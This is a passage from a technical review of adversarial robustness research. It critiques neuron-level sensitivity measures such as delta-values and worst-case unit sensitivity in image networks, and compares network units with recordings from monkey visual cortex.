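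The explanation is also partly circular. A class score is the sum of activations multiplied by weights, so when the most active channels have only moderate weights, the score tends to be low whatever the underlying reason. The averages also include images that the network misclassifies. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) reports that an adversarially trained network misclassified 32.8% of clean cats and 82.4% of attacked ones, compared with 6.1% and 34.3% of cars. If the ResNet-18 behaved similarly, it misclassified about a third of the clean cats in its average, and the poor alignment could be a result of those errors. Plotting only correctly classified images would help separate poor alignment from misclassification.

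Su and colleagues found that after ordinary adversarial training, each class's average activations (minus the overall average) pointed in nearly the same direction as its final weights, on both clean and attacked training images. This alignment was much weaker in networks trained with TRADES that fitted the training data equally well. Yet in tests by Yan and colleagues, TRADES had higher robust accuracy than ordinary adversarial training under 20 steps of PGD (50.27% compared with 46.62%). Close alignment therefore doesn't seem necessary for robustness, although it might still explain differences between classes within one network.

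The gap in robustness between classes is well established. Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, tested four defences on CIFAR-10 under PGD. Automobile was the most robust class and cat the least robust in all four, with gaps of 43 to 51 points. Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, instead measured a lower bound on the change needed to alter a prediction. Cat scored lowest in 13 of 17 robust networks and dog in the other four, while automobile scored highest in ten. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) identifies cat and deer as the most vulnerable classes for ResNet-18, and deer also scored poorly in the network of Yan and colleagues, at 25.5%.

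*Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) reports that adversarial training tends to widen the accuracy gaps between classes that standard networks already have. Methods designed to narrow these gaps have had limited success. The one proposed in *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) reached 50.25% accuracy overall under AutoAttack and 31.00% in its worst class, compared with 48.17% and 25.90% for TRADES.

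Because the same classes do badly under different defences, Tian and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the dataset. Their networks often confused cats with dogs but rarely confused animals with vehicles. Shah and colleagues likewise point to the visual similarity of cats and dogs. This fits the pattern in the weights. If a channel responds to fur, a large weight for "cat" would also raise the "cat" score of many dog images, so training may settle on moderate weights for both classes. Similarity between classes would then cause the poor alignment, making the two explanations compatible.

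However, shared channels don't always make a class fragile. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) multiplied each channel's activation by its weight for the image's own class, averaged the products over attacked images of that class, and compared the averages between classes. More similar averages meant that two classes relied on more of the same channels. Classes shared more channels at epoch 108 of 200, when the network was most robust, than at the end of training, when its robust accuracy on test images had fallen.

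Wei and colleagues argue that a feature shared by two classes raises the rival's score but also helps rule out the remaining classes. Their example is wheels, which automobiles and trucks share, yet automobile is usually the most robust class. Cats may therefore be fragile more because they lack other, robust features that separate them from dogs than because the two share many features.

### Suppressing the negatively relevant channels

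Suppressing over-activated, negatively relevant channels should make a network more robust if those channels cause errors. Yan and colleagues object that Bai and colleagues never showed that their method suppressed the intended channels. If that is right, a change in accuracy would be weak evidence of whether those channels cause errors.

Yan and colleagues' method estimates each channel's relevance and multiplies negatively relevant channels by almost zero. This raised accuracy under 20 steps of PGD from 46.64% to 49.87%, and a second version that also favours the most relevant channels reached 51.23%. These results support the hypothesis only weakly, because the second version's lead shrank to 0.3 points under 100 steps of PGD when Yan and colleagues compared the networks at their best points in training, and adding the method to TRADES lowered accuracy from 48.83% to 43.65%.

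## How far one neuron must move to change the answer

Splitting the lost margin among the channels works only after an attack. In *One Neuron to Fool Them All*, Anshuman Suri and David Evans proposed a score that requires only the clean image and the network. They pick one neuron, hold all the others fixed, and find the smallest change to its output that would make the network misclassify the image:

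$$\Delta(i,x) = \min\left\{\,|\delta| \;:\; \tilde D^{\,i}_{\delta}(x) \neq D(x)\right\} .$$

Here $D(x)$ is the network's prediction for image $x$, and $\tilde D^{\,i}_{\delta}(x)$ is its prediction after $\delta$ is added to the output of neuron $i$. The paper calls this quantity both delta-value and neuron sensitivity, but Zhang and colleagues had already used the second name for the measured shift. A low delta-value means a sensitive neuron, the reverse of the earlier scores.

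### Dividing the margin by the weights

In the penultimate layer, adding $\delta$ to channel $k$ changes the margin by $\left(w_k^{\text{true}} - w_k^{\text{rival}}\right)\delta$. The answer flips once the margin passes zero, so the delta-value is the margin divided by the size of the weight difference:

$$\Delta_k = \frac{\text{margin}}{\left|w_k^{\text{true}} - w_k^{\text{rival}}\right|} .$$

The clean margin in the four-channel example is 3.9, which gives the following values.

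| Channel | Weight difference | Change needed to reach a tie | Delta-value | Change in pooled activation under attack | Share of the needed change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 4 to 0.1 | 3.9 | −1 | 26% |
| 2 | +0.5 | 1 to −6.8 | 7.8 | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | −6 | 0.1 to 0.75 | 0.65 | +0.5 | 77% |
| 4 | 0 | none is enough | infinite | +1.2 | 0% |

The delta-value ranks channel 3, which causes most of the damage, as the most sensitive and the harmless channel 4 as the least. Neuron sensitivity, which compares the feature maps before pooling, ranked channel 3 last (0.5) and channel 4 second (1.2), behind channel 2 (2.0). The delta-value gives a better ranking here because it includes the weights.

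Channel 2 could never reach the value needed to flip the answer, because its output comes from a ReLU and can't go below zero. Channel 1 can just reach its value, because it contributes 4 and the margin is 3.9. In general, a channel that supports the true class can flip the answer by itself only if it contributes more than the whole margin. The code that Suri (2020) published with the paper assumes that features are never negative.

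Even for a positive value, there may be no allowed change to the image that produces it. *APEX* (2026), which probes networks by adding random noise to their activations, treats the ability to create such states as an advantage. For adversarial robustness it is a drawback, because an attacker can alter only the image.

With more than two classes, the highest-scoring wrong class isn't always the one that needs the smallest change in a given channel to tie with the true class. Suppose a third class is 5 points behind the true class, and channel 1's weight for the true class exceeds its weight for the third class by 2.5. Channel 1 then needs to fall by only 2 to tie the two classes, so its delta-value is 2 instead of 3.9.

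Suri and Evans computed delta-values only for the penultimate layer, where the formula is exact. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, had already derived a more general distance, the smallest movement of a whole layer that produces a tie between two classes. For a layer with activations $h$, it is approximately

$$\frac{\left|S_{\text{true}} - S_{\text{rival}}\right|}{\left\lVert \nabla_h S_{\text{true}} - \nabla_h S_{\text{rival}}\right\rVert_q} ,$$

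where $q$ depends on how one measures the movement. In the penultimate layer, the gradients are the final weights. If one adds up the changes in all channels, the denominator is the largest weight difference, and the distance is 3.9/6 = 0.65. This is channel 3's delta-value, because the cheapest way to a tie is to move only the most sensitive channel. If one counts only the largest change in any channel, the denominator is the sum of the weight differences, 7.5, and moving every channel by 0.52 is enough. (*On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) notes that researchers use "margin" both for distances like these and for the difference between class scores.)

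In earlier layers, the formula is only an approximation because it treats the rest of the network as linear. Evans and Tanner (2026; a different Evans) had a similar difficulty in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* when calculating the smallest change to a layer's weights that would alter a prediction. Their formula is exact only if the later layers can be inverted. ReLUs and pooling prevent this, so the method then gives only an upper bound on the smallest change.

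### Similar delta-values in fragile and robust networks

Suri and Evans compared the delta-values of a standard VGG-19 and an adversarially trained one on CIFAR-10. The two distributions were similar, with many low values in both. Zhang and colleagues found a large drop in neuron sensitivity after adversarial training. These findings are compatible because neuron sensitivity measures how far an attack pushes a channel, while the delta-value measures how far that channel alone would have to move to change the answer. Training can therefore reduce neuron sensitivity without changing the delta-values.

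The two can be combined. Let $\delta_k$ be the signed change that would bring the margin to zero if only channel $k$ moved. As long as the rival stays the same, the attack succeeds when

$$\sum_k \frac{F'_k - F_k}{\delta_k} > 1 .$$

This is the lost margin divided by the original margin. In the example, the shares in the table's last column add up to about 103%, so the answer flips even though no channel has reached its delta-value. If adversarial training cut each shift to a quarter of its size without changing the delta-values, the total would be 26%, and a margin of 2.9 would remain.

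Adversarial training can also shrink the margin, the numerator of the delta-value, which is a reason not to expect higher delta-values afterward. For a correctly classified image, the margin is the gap between the highest and second-highest class scores. In *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021) measured this gap in ResNet-18 networks. The gaps were much smaller in the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network than in the standard one, with a peak at zero and few above five. In *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) also found that adversarially trained networks are less confident, even on clean images. If the VGG-19 networks behave the same way, similar delta-values imply that each neuron's influence on the margin shrank along with the margin.

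Seguin and colleagues found that within a single adversarially trained network, images with large gaps were much more likely to survive an attack, which wasn't true of standard networks. For a given rival and fixed weights, a neuron's delta-value on an image is proportional to the margin, so it should also help predict which images survive in an adversarially trained network, but it doesn't show which of two networks is more robust.

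Part of the similarity between the two distributions could come from the scaling. Dividing a delta-value by the neuron's standard deviation over ordinary images would make it independent of the scale of the neuron's output. Multiplying all the final weights by ten doesn't change the delta-value, since the margin grows by the same factor. However, the paper's formula and Suri's code also subtract the neuron's average output before dividing, which makes little sense because the delta-value is a change in output, not a level.

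Suppose channel 1 has an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and channel 3 has an average of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Dividing by the standard deviation alone gives 7.8 for channel 1 and 3.25 for channel 3, so channel 3 ranks as more sensitive. Subtracting the averages first gives −0.2 and 2.75, so channel 1 ranks as more sensitive. The attack code uses this second calculation to decide which neurons are easiest to attack.

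### Attacking through one neuron

To test whether delta-values matter for real images, Suri and Evans designed an attack that targets a single neuron. The attacker records the penultimate activations for the clean image and changes one of them by its delta-value. The attacker then uses gradient descent to search for an image within epsilon of the original whose activations are as close as possible to this target. In the versions with 4, 8 or 16 neurons, the attacker tries each neuron separately and succeeds if any attempt works.

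The results below are for VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 at an epsilon of 8/255. PGD had 100 steps and 20 restarts.

| Network | Clean accuracy | 1 neuron | 4 neurons | 8 neurons | 16 neurons | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.0% | 34.1% | 74.9% | 96.6% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Adversarially trained | 78.3% | 15.7% | 33.2% | 41.2% | 47.9% | 53.4% |
| Trained for high delta-values | 92.9% | 27.4% | 56.9% | 64.6% | 66.9% | 49.9% |

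Moving one neuron at 4/255 was enough to change a standard ResNet-50's answer for 98.1% of ImageNet images. ImageNet has a thousand classes, so a small change can reach many more wrong answers. Success rates were lower against an adversarially trained ResNet-50, at 31.9% for one neuron and 48.6% for sixteen.

The extra attempts raise the attacker's success rate by very different amounts in the two main CIFAR-10 networks. If all sixteen attempts were independent and each had the one-neuron success rate, at least one would succeed on 99.9% of images in the standard network, exactly the observed figure. For the adversarially trained network, the same calculation gives 93.5%, but the observed figure is 47.9%. Attempts on different neurons there mostly change the answer on the same images, and none of the sixteen changes it on about half of the images. This fits the finding that robust networks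 have many images with very small margins.

The target sets the other neurons to their original values, but nothing holds them there, so the results do not show that one neuron causes the error in a third of the images. By default, Suri's code keeps whichever image most increases the loss of the whole network, and it counts a success whenever the prediction changes, even if the chosen neuron did not reach its delta-value. The code can optionally record how often the neuron reached that value, but the paper does not report those figures.

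In the adversarially trained networks, the success rate fell as the delta-value rose, as expected, but only for roughly the first 400 of the 512 neurons. The pattern disappeared among the remaining, least sensitive neurons. Suri and Evans explain that these neurons hardly vary over the dataset, so no image is likely to push them to their delta-values. Attacks that targeted them still changed some predictions, which suggests that changes in other neurons were largely responsible. The decline over the first 400 neurons is evidence that a neuron with a low delta-value is a good target for an attack, but it does not show that the targeted neuron changes the prediction alone.

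The single-neuron and PGD success rates may also be measured differently. The paper describes the success rate as one minus accuracy, which would count images the network already misclassifies. The single-neuron rates can't count all of these errors, because the one-neuron rate in the adversarially trained network is 15.7%, lower than the network's 21.7% error rate on clean images. If the PGD rate of 53.4% does count them, PGD overturned only about 32% of images in this network, and its rate isn't comparable with the sixteen-neuron rate of 47.9%.

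### Removing the sensitive neurons

Suri and Evans found that removing sensitive neurons made a network less robust, though they had hoped to make it more robust. Removing the 20% of neurons with the lowest average delta-values reduced clean accuracy by 9 points and robustness by 3 points. Removing nearly half of the neurons, starting with the highest delta-values, barely changed either.

They think this contradicts Ilyas and colleagues' account of robust and useful features. If sensitive neurons were the useful but non-robust features, removing them should lower clean accuracy and raise robust accuracy.

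But a low delta-value doesn't make a neuron non-robust in that sense, which depends on what an attacker can do to the feature by changing the image. The delta-value doesn't measure this. If no allowed change to the image could move channel 1, its delta-value would still be 3.9. Adversarial training should give large weights to features that are hard to move, and large weights produce low delta-values. Removing those neurons would then reduce both kinds of accuracy, which is what happened. So the pruning result is compatible with the account and mostly shows that the network relies on its sensitive neurons.

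Other evidence suggests that the weights matter. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) grouped the neurons of a ResNet-18 by the size of their weights and disturbed one group at a time. On CIFAR-10, a 5% disturbance to the tenth with the largest weights cut accuracy sharply, while disturbing the other groups had a negligible effect. On Mini-ImageNet, however, a disturbance of fixed size to the tenth with the smallest weights also cut accuracy steeply, so altering neurons with small weights isn't always harmless.

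The four-channel example shows how removing a sensitive neuron can help with one image and hurt with others. Without channel 3, the network classifies the attacked image correctly. But channel 3 favours the rival class by 6 points for every unit of activation, so it is probably the network's main evidence for clean images of that class.

A neuron may also combine a robust signal with a fragile one. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) showed that mixing a robust, useful feature with a non-robust, useless one can produce a feature that counts as useful and non-robust. Removing such a neuron would discard the useful part too. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows these mixtures but argue that mixtures can't explain their experiments. If the features had been mixtures, the attack used to build the training set where every cat was relabeled as a dog would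 have flipped only the useless part. The new network would then have learned to link the useful part with the wrong class and failed on ordinary test images.

The pruning test was also harsh, because the published code sets the removed neurons' final weights to zero and doesn't retrain the network. The published script stops with an error whichever neurons the user asks it to remove, so the reported results must come from another version. In *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness*, Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner (2023) reviewed earlier work on pruning and robustness. The two studies that found a benefit from pruning without adversarial training had both retrained their networks afterwards, and neither had tested them with PGD. In the survey by Piras and colleagues, most methods that prune a network after training also add more adversarial training afterwards. If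 Suri and Evans had done the same, the remaining neurons might have made up some of the lost accuracy.

### Training for high delta-values

Since removing neurons didn't work, Suri and Evans tried to train a network without very sensitive ones. Raising the delta-values directly failed because the network could do this by inflating its class scores or shrinking its weights, without becoming more robust. They replaced this objective with two penalties, each applied to the neurons with the largest values (16 by default in the code). The first penalises large differences between a neuron's weights for different classes. The second penalises a neuron's contribution to the difference between two class scores, divided by the layer's total activation.

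In the example, the weight differences are 1, 0.5, 6 and 0, so the first penalty falls mainly on channel 3. The clean contributions, divided by the total activation of 6.1, have magnitudes of 0.66, 0.08, 0.10 and 0, so the second penalty falls mainly on channel 1. Together, the penalties push the network to spread its evidence over many neurons. In the trained VGG-19, nearly all neurons had high delta-values and nearly all were active, whereas adversarial training had silenced more activations than standard training.

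This network kept a clean accuracy of 92.9% and trained almost as fast as a standard network. PGD attacks against it succeeded on 49.9% of images, compared with 53.4% for the adversarially trained network. Based on these PGD results, the paper describes this network as more robust than the adversarially trained one under this limit.

The sixteen-neuron attack undermines that claim, because it succeeded on 66.9% of images. Each of those images was misclassified either from the start or after the attack, so the network's robust accuracy is at most 33.1%, not the 50.1% that PGD suggests. The adversarially trained network's accuracy under PGD was 46.6%. PGD did at least as well as the sixteen-neuron attack on the other two networks in the table, but on this one it missed adversarial images that it could have found. The sixteen-neuron attack also did better when the limit applied to the overall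 size of the change, succeeding on 45.5% of images against 41.1% for PGD.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe how this can happen. Some defences disrupt the gradients that an attack follows, so the attack fails even though harmful images exist and a differently designed attack can find them. One possible cause in this case is very large class scores, which can make the gradient of the usual loss too small to follow accurately. The single-neuron attack would avoid this problem because it targets activations. Measuring the class scores or running AutoAttack would help test this explanation.

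Another result in the paper fits this explanation. Adversarial images made on a standard network often fooled the network trained for high delta-values, while images made on adversarially trained networks didn't. Suri and Evans suspect that the standard and high-delta networks have similar boundaries between classes. They give no success rates, but if images made on the standard network fooled the high-delta network more often than PGD run directly on it, that would strongly suggest misleading gradients, since an attacker with full access should do at least as well as one without it.

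High delta-values also give limited protection because small movements in many neurons can add up. Suppose a layer has 512 active neurons, each with a weight difference of magnitude 0.1, and the margin is 5.12. Any one neuron would have to move by 51.2 to flip the answer, so every delta-value is very high. Yet the answer also flips if all 512 neurons move by just over 0.1 in the harmful direction. The whole-layer distance of Elsayed and colleagues reflects this weakness if it measures movement by the largest change in any channel. They trained networks to increase such distances in several layers at once and report improvements of up to 14% over common baselines on CIFAR-10 under attack.

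## Attacks aimed at a single unit, in networks and in monkey visual cortex

An attack on a single channel can usually change that channel's activation much more than an attack on the classifier's loss does. For very small perturbations to the image, the difference is easy to calculate.

Suppose the attacker may change the image by a total of $\epsilon$, and let $\nabla F_k$ be the gradient of channel $k$'s pooled activation with respect to the pixels. An attack aimed at the channel follows this gradient and changes the activation by $\epsilon\lVert\nabla F_k\rVert$. An attack on the margin follows a weighted sum of all the channels' gradients, so it changes channel $k$ by only

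$$\epsilon\,\lVert\nabla F_k\rVert\,\left|\cos\theta_k\right| ,$$

where $\theta_k$ is the angle between the channel's own gradient and the weighted sum. In a layer of 512 channels whose gradients are equally long and at right angles to each other, and whose weight differences have equal size, the cosine is $1/\sqrt{512}$, or about 0.04. The attack on the margin then moves each channel by about 4% of what an aimed attack could achieve. Real channels share their early filters, so their gradients overlap and the gap is probably smaller.

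### The largest shift, divided by the normal spread

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, measured this larger movement in networks and in a monkey's brain. (They are not the team behind the 2021 evaluation framework.) For unit $i$ with response $r_i(x)$ to image $x$, they define

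$$s_i(x,\epsilon) = \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 < \epsilon} \left|r_i(x) - r_i(x+\delta)\right| , \qquad \tilde s_i(\epsilon) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\left[s_i(x,\epsilon)\right]}{\sigma_i} .$$

The first quantity is the largest change that any allowed perturbation $\delta$ produces in the unit's response to one image. The second, worst-case unit sensitivity, averages this change over images and divides by $\sigma_i$, the standard deviation of the unit's response over many clean images. A score of 1 means the attack changes the unit's response by one standard deviation on average. For comparison, if a unit's responses are normally distributed, its responses to two unrelated images differ by 1.13 standard deviations on average.

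The L2 limit here caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, which are scaled from 0 to 1. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so an L2 change of 1 spread evenly across them alters each by about two-thirds of one step on the 0-to-255 scale. Turning a single black pixel white takes a larger L2 change, 1.73.

Dividing by the spread removes the scale problem that affects feature vulnerability. It also lets Guo and colleagues compare network units, whose outputs have arbitrary scales, with neurons, whose responses are measured in spikes per second. The four-channel network shows how the score behaves on one image. The aimed changes and spreads below are invented.

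| Channel | Pooled change, attack on the loss | Largest pooled change, attack aimed at the channel | Spread over clean images | Worst-case sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 0 | +2.0 | 0.4 | 5.0 |
| 3 | +0.5 | +0.8 | 0.2 | 4.0 |
| 4 | +1.2 | +1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

Channel 2, whose pooled activation didn't change under the attack on the loss, now has the highest score. Multiplying channel 3's output by ten would raise its change to 8 and its spread to 2, leaving its score at 4.0. But like neuron sensitivity, the score ignores the final weights. Channel 2 supports the true class, so raising it by 2 adds 1 point to the margin in favor of the right answer. Channel 3's rise of 0.8 exceeds its delta-value of 0.65, so the attack aimed at it would flip the answer if the other channels didn't change. Researchers who use one neuron to flip the class measure whether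 the answer flips, whereas Guo and colleagues measure only how much the unit's activation changes.

Dividing by the standard deviation also makes the score ambiguous. A unit that outputs 1 on one image in a hundred and 0 on the rest has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so an attack that raises its output from 0 to 1 scores 10. A score of 10 can therefore mean that the attack drove a unit far outside its normal range, or only that it switched on a rarely active unit.

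### Searching for the worst case in a network

For networks, Guo and colleagues attacked units in the penultimate layer of ResNet-50, after average pooling. They had full access to the weights. For each unit and image, they ran 100 PGD attacks of 250 steps from random starting points and kept the largest change.

They adapted PGD in several ways to keep it from settling on a poor solution. They searched separately for the largest increase and the largest decrease in activation. The increase was usually larger, as expected after a ReLU, since activations can't fall below zero. They ran the search first with twice the permitted limit and then with the permitted limit, because larger limits gave faster progress. Step sizes began at $\epsilon$ and shrank by 10% whenever progress stopped.

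This is a far more thorough search than the attacks behind the earlier scores, which mostly used a few dozen steps.

### Six days of recordings

The inferior temporal cortex (IT) is the last stage of the pathway that primates use to recognise objects. Guo and colleagues treat it as loosely equivalent to a network's penultimate layer. Nobody can calculate the gradient of a real neuron's response with respect to the pixels, so they designed their attacks on a network model of the neurons and showed the resulting images to the animal.

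Two electrode arrays in a macaque's IT cortex provided 21 recording sites, each picking up the combined spikes of several neurons near the electrode. The model was an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with an added linear layer that used the activations of one late layer to predict the responses at the 21 sites. Of the layers screened across several networks, this late layer ranked first on all three criteria: similarity to IT, prediction of IT responses, and how well perturbations aimed at the layer changed the responses of real neurons.

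The experiment then ran as a daily cycle.

1. The researchers took a batch of clean photographs. The first batch had 1,000, one from each ImageNet class.
2. For each site they used PGD on the model to find a perturbation that would raise the response and one that would lower it, and kept whichever had the larger predicted effect.
3. The monkey kept its eyes on a fixed point while clean and altered images appeared in random order, each for 100 milliseconds and at least twice. A session took about five hours. On average, 25 minutes separated a clean image from its altered version, so the neurons are unlikely to have responded differently just because they had adapted to the picture.
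4. The researchers counted the spikes at each site between 70 and 170 milliseconds after an image appeared.
5. They retrained the whole model on the responses to both kinds of image, then began again the next day with new photographs.

The first round of attacks was close to guessing because the linear layer had random weights, but the attacks improved as the model learned from its failures. At a limit of 1, they changed the real neurons' responses 2.7 times as much on the sixth day as on the second. By then they had a much larger effect than random noise of the same size or blending in a little of another image. The main results use only the last day, with 42 images per site at each limit.

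Unlike the activations of a network unit, a neuron's spike counts vary from one showing of an image to the next, so the average absolute difference between counts is above zero even when the perturbation does nothing. Guo and colleagues avoided this problem by using the previous day's model to predict the direction of each change. They then averaged the changes, counting those in the wrong direction as negative, so that pure noise averages out to zero. Any wrong prediction lowers the estimate, so this method can understate the neurons' sensitivity but shouldn't overstate it.

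### Cortical sites and network units compared

On average, the responses of units in the standard ResNet-50 changed by more than ten times their normal spread. Perturbations of the same size changed the responses of the cortical sites about a tenth as much. Most people would expect this, because small image changes easily fool standard networks but rarely seem to fool people.

Surprisingly, units in a ResNet-50 and a wider variant, both adversarially trained with an L2 limit of 3, shifted slightly less than the cortical sites did. Because this attack targets each unit directly, the smaller shifts than in the standard network are better evidence that adversarial training stabilizes individual units than lower neuron sensitivity is. The drop also can't be an effect of activation scale. Some of it could come from a change in how often units are active, since a rarely active unit easily gets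 a high score, and Carletti and colleagues found more always-active feature maps in adversarially trained networks. Reporting each unit's largest shift relative to its maximum over clean images, as well as relative to its spread, would help settle this.

The shift grew significantly at all 21 cortical sites as the limit rose from 1 to 10. The team repeated the measurement at three sites on 100 images with more showings, and most images gave the same rising curve.

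Some of the shifts were large enough to overturn a site's apparent preference for a category. The researchers found the ImageNet categories that each site responded to most and least, then altered images from the least preferred one. Across 17 sites, raising the response to the level of a preferred image took an average limit of 4.0. Elsewhere the paper gives this average as slightly above 2.5, which is the value for its example site. At a limit of 10, the altered images drove the sites to 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for their most preferred categories. Most of these images still didn't look like members of the preferred category. The two firing rates are in spikes per second, so they don't depend on the division by the spread.

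### Which way the lower bound pushes

The measured sensitivity of the cortical sites is a lower bound because the attacks came from an imperfect model. Where the model differs from the real neurons, an attack uses part of its allowed perturbation on changes that don't affect them, so a better model would find larger shifts. The robust networks already scored slightly lower than this measurement, and a better experiment on the monkey would widen the gap.

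Guo and colleagues conclude that further experiments can only confirm that robust network units are at least as robust as these cortical sites. But the network sensitivity figures are lower bounds too, because PGD may miss the worst perturbation. The measured gap is so small that even a modest underestimate of network sensitivity could reverse the order. The cortical underestimate is surely much larger, though, because the network search had exact gradients and 100 attempts, while four more days of data nearly tripled the cortical figure at the smallest perturbation limit.

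A follow-up from the same laboratory also indicates how much an imperfect model reduces precision. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues, 2025) replaced the monkey with units sampled from the laboratory's own network, so the underlying model was correct and only the fitted linear layer could be wrong. The ratio of intended effect to side effects was still five times worse than the model predicted.

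The comparison is also limited to one animal, 21 sites and two robust networks. It sets single network units against small groups of neurons, and nobody knows whether the individual neurons would score higher or lower than their sum.

### Unsteady neurons and steady perception

These results don't show that a monkey's vision is as easy to fool as a network, because the animal had no recognition task and so gave no wrong answers to count. Each attack also targeted only one site, while recognition depends on a great many neurons. Guo and colleagues suggest two explanations for why perception seems robust when individual neurons are fragile. Perception may be less robust than it looks, or the brain may correct the errors by combining the responses of many neurons or at a later stage.

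Gaziv and colleagues' results make the second explanation more plausible. In three monkeys, they designed perturbations to raise activity at one IT site without changing its neighbours. In an experiment with seven sites, they shifted three targets by averages of 5.4, 3.8 and 3.5 standard deviations, and the other sites usually changed very little. The altered images looked almost the same as the originals. If a perturbation can shift one site this much and hardly affect the rest, a decision that draws on millions of neurons could easily stay the same, much as the margin did despite channel 4's large shift. But the researchers didn't test what the monkeys perceived, and the model consistently predicted stronger effects than they measured.

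Guo and colleagues ran one test on people, in which fifty participants saw pairs of images in quick succession and judged whether they were identical. At a perturbation limit of 1, they were right 51% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The smallest perturbations that changed the monkey's neural responses are therefore practically invisible to people, though participants didn't report what they thought the images showed. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023) reports that adversarial perturbations can have some influence on human judgement too.

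Networks and monkey neurons can be similarly sensitive to perturbations and still represent images differently. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared nine adversarially trained ImageNet networks with recordings from monkey IT and V4, an earlier visual area. The networks' representations closely resembled each other but not the monkeys'.

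The same caution applies to behaviour. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 images on which two robust classifiers confidently disagreed, then asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each classifier matched people's choices only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. These figures are weaker evidence against the classifiers than they may seem, because exactly one of the two answers matches each person's choice, so the average has to be 50%. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the images. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

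### Sensitivity curves for models of visual cortex

Neuroscientists often model a brain region by fitting a linear layer on top of a trained image network, as Guo and colleagues did for their 21 sites. Many such models predict brain responses about equally well. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (McNeal and Ratan Murty, 2025) examines whether attacks aimed at the predicted responses can distinguish these models.

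They used existing brain scans of people looking at photographs and modelled three regions, which respond most to faces, bodies and scenes. The unit is a voxel, a small block of tissue whose signal reflects a very large number of neurons. They built models from 14 standard networks and from ResNet-50s adversarially trained at L2 limits of 0.1, 1, 3 and 5. For each voxel, they took the largest change in the predicted response that a short attack could produce. Their formula does not divide by the normal spread, but they report that rescaling the voxel responses made no significant difference.

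Plotting this change against the size of the perturbation gives a sensitivity curve. The curves rose steeply for standard models, whose predictions had already changed a lot at a size limit of 1. They were much flatter for adversarially trained models. Shuffled noise of the same size had almost no effect on any of the models, so the direction of the perturbation matters far more than its size.

VGG16 had one of the steepest curves, and BLIP2, a network trained on images and text, was the steadiest of the standard models. McNeal's slides (2025) on the study list the models in what appears to be their order at a limit of 5, from least to most stable. Older convolutional networks such as VGG16, SqueezeNet, MobileNet and AlexNet come first. Networks trained without labels or with text are near the stable end, followed by the adversarially trained ResNet-50s. The middle of the ranking is uncertain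 because the order changed slightly when the attack capped the change to each pixel instead of the overall change.

Sensitivity separated the models much better than accuracy did. In an earlier version of the work, *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose key differences between ANN-based vision encoding models*, McNeal, Deb and Murty (2025) divided each measure by its maximum and found a variance across models of 0.025 for sensitivity and 0.002 for accuracy. But a wide spread doesn't make a measure a good test of resemblance to the brain, since the number of weights in each network would separate the models too.

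The test requires knowing the brain's own sensitivity, which McNeal's slides mark as unknown. McNeal and Ratan Murty assume that brain responses should hardly change when the image changes imperceptibly, so they treat a flatter curve as better. That assumption looks wrong for single sites in monkey cortex. By their account, people don't notice noise with a limit of 5, yet Guo and colleagues needed only about 4 to make a site respond to a non-preferred image as it would to a preferred one. A voxel may well be steadier than a single site because it averages over many neurons. Still, the correct curve is probably not flat, and a model could be too stable to match the brain.

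Adversarial training may also reduce accuracy on brain data. The earlier version reported a reduction, but the later paper describes the robust models as about as accurate as the standard ones.

### Whether perturbations carry over between models

If several models have captured the same property of the brain, a perturbation that changes one model's output should change the others' too. McNeal and Ratan Murty tested this with a single gradient step at a limit of 5, aimed at the average of each region's 50 most reliable voxels. Perturbations from one standard model had little effect on other standard models or on robust ones. Perturbations from robust models transferred somewhat better, though they always worked best on the model that produced them. Whole sets of sensitive directions also overlapped very little between standard models and more between robust ones.

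The overlap may be higher simply because all the robust models are ResNet-50s trained in the same way at different limits, while the standard models mostly have different architectures. Robust models with different architectures would make the comparison fairer.

In a second test, each perturbation grew until it changed its own model's prediction by a fixed amount. Robust models needed much larger perturbations, which also reliably changed the other models' predictions and visibly altered the images. Perturbations meant to raise the face region's response made the image look more like a face, while those meant to raise the scene region's response turned people into background.

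This second result is weaker evidence of shared sensitivity to tiny changes, because any decent model of a face region should respond when a face appears. The control, noise of equal size, had less effect, but it doesn't make a face appear in the image. A stricter control would be to enlarge the standard models' perturbations to the same size and test whether they also transfer.

### Whether they carry over to recorded neurons

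McNeal and Ratan Murty made no new recordings, so they couldn't test this, but other groups have done so in monkeys. In *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) fitted two models to the same IT sites, one based on a standard ResNet-50 and one on an adversarially trained version. The models predicted responses to natural images about equally well. The researchers then used each model to alter ten photographs in eleven graded steps, from images predicted to suppress a site to images predicted to excite it, and showed the altered images to the monkey the next day.

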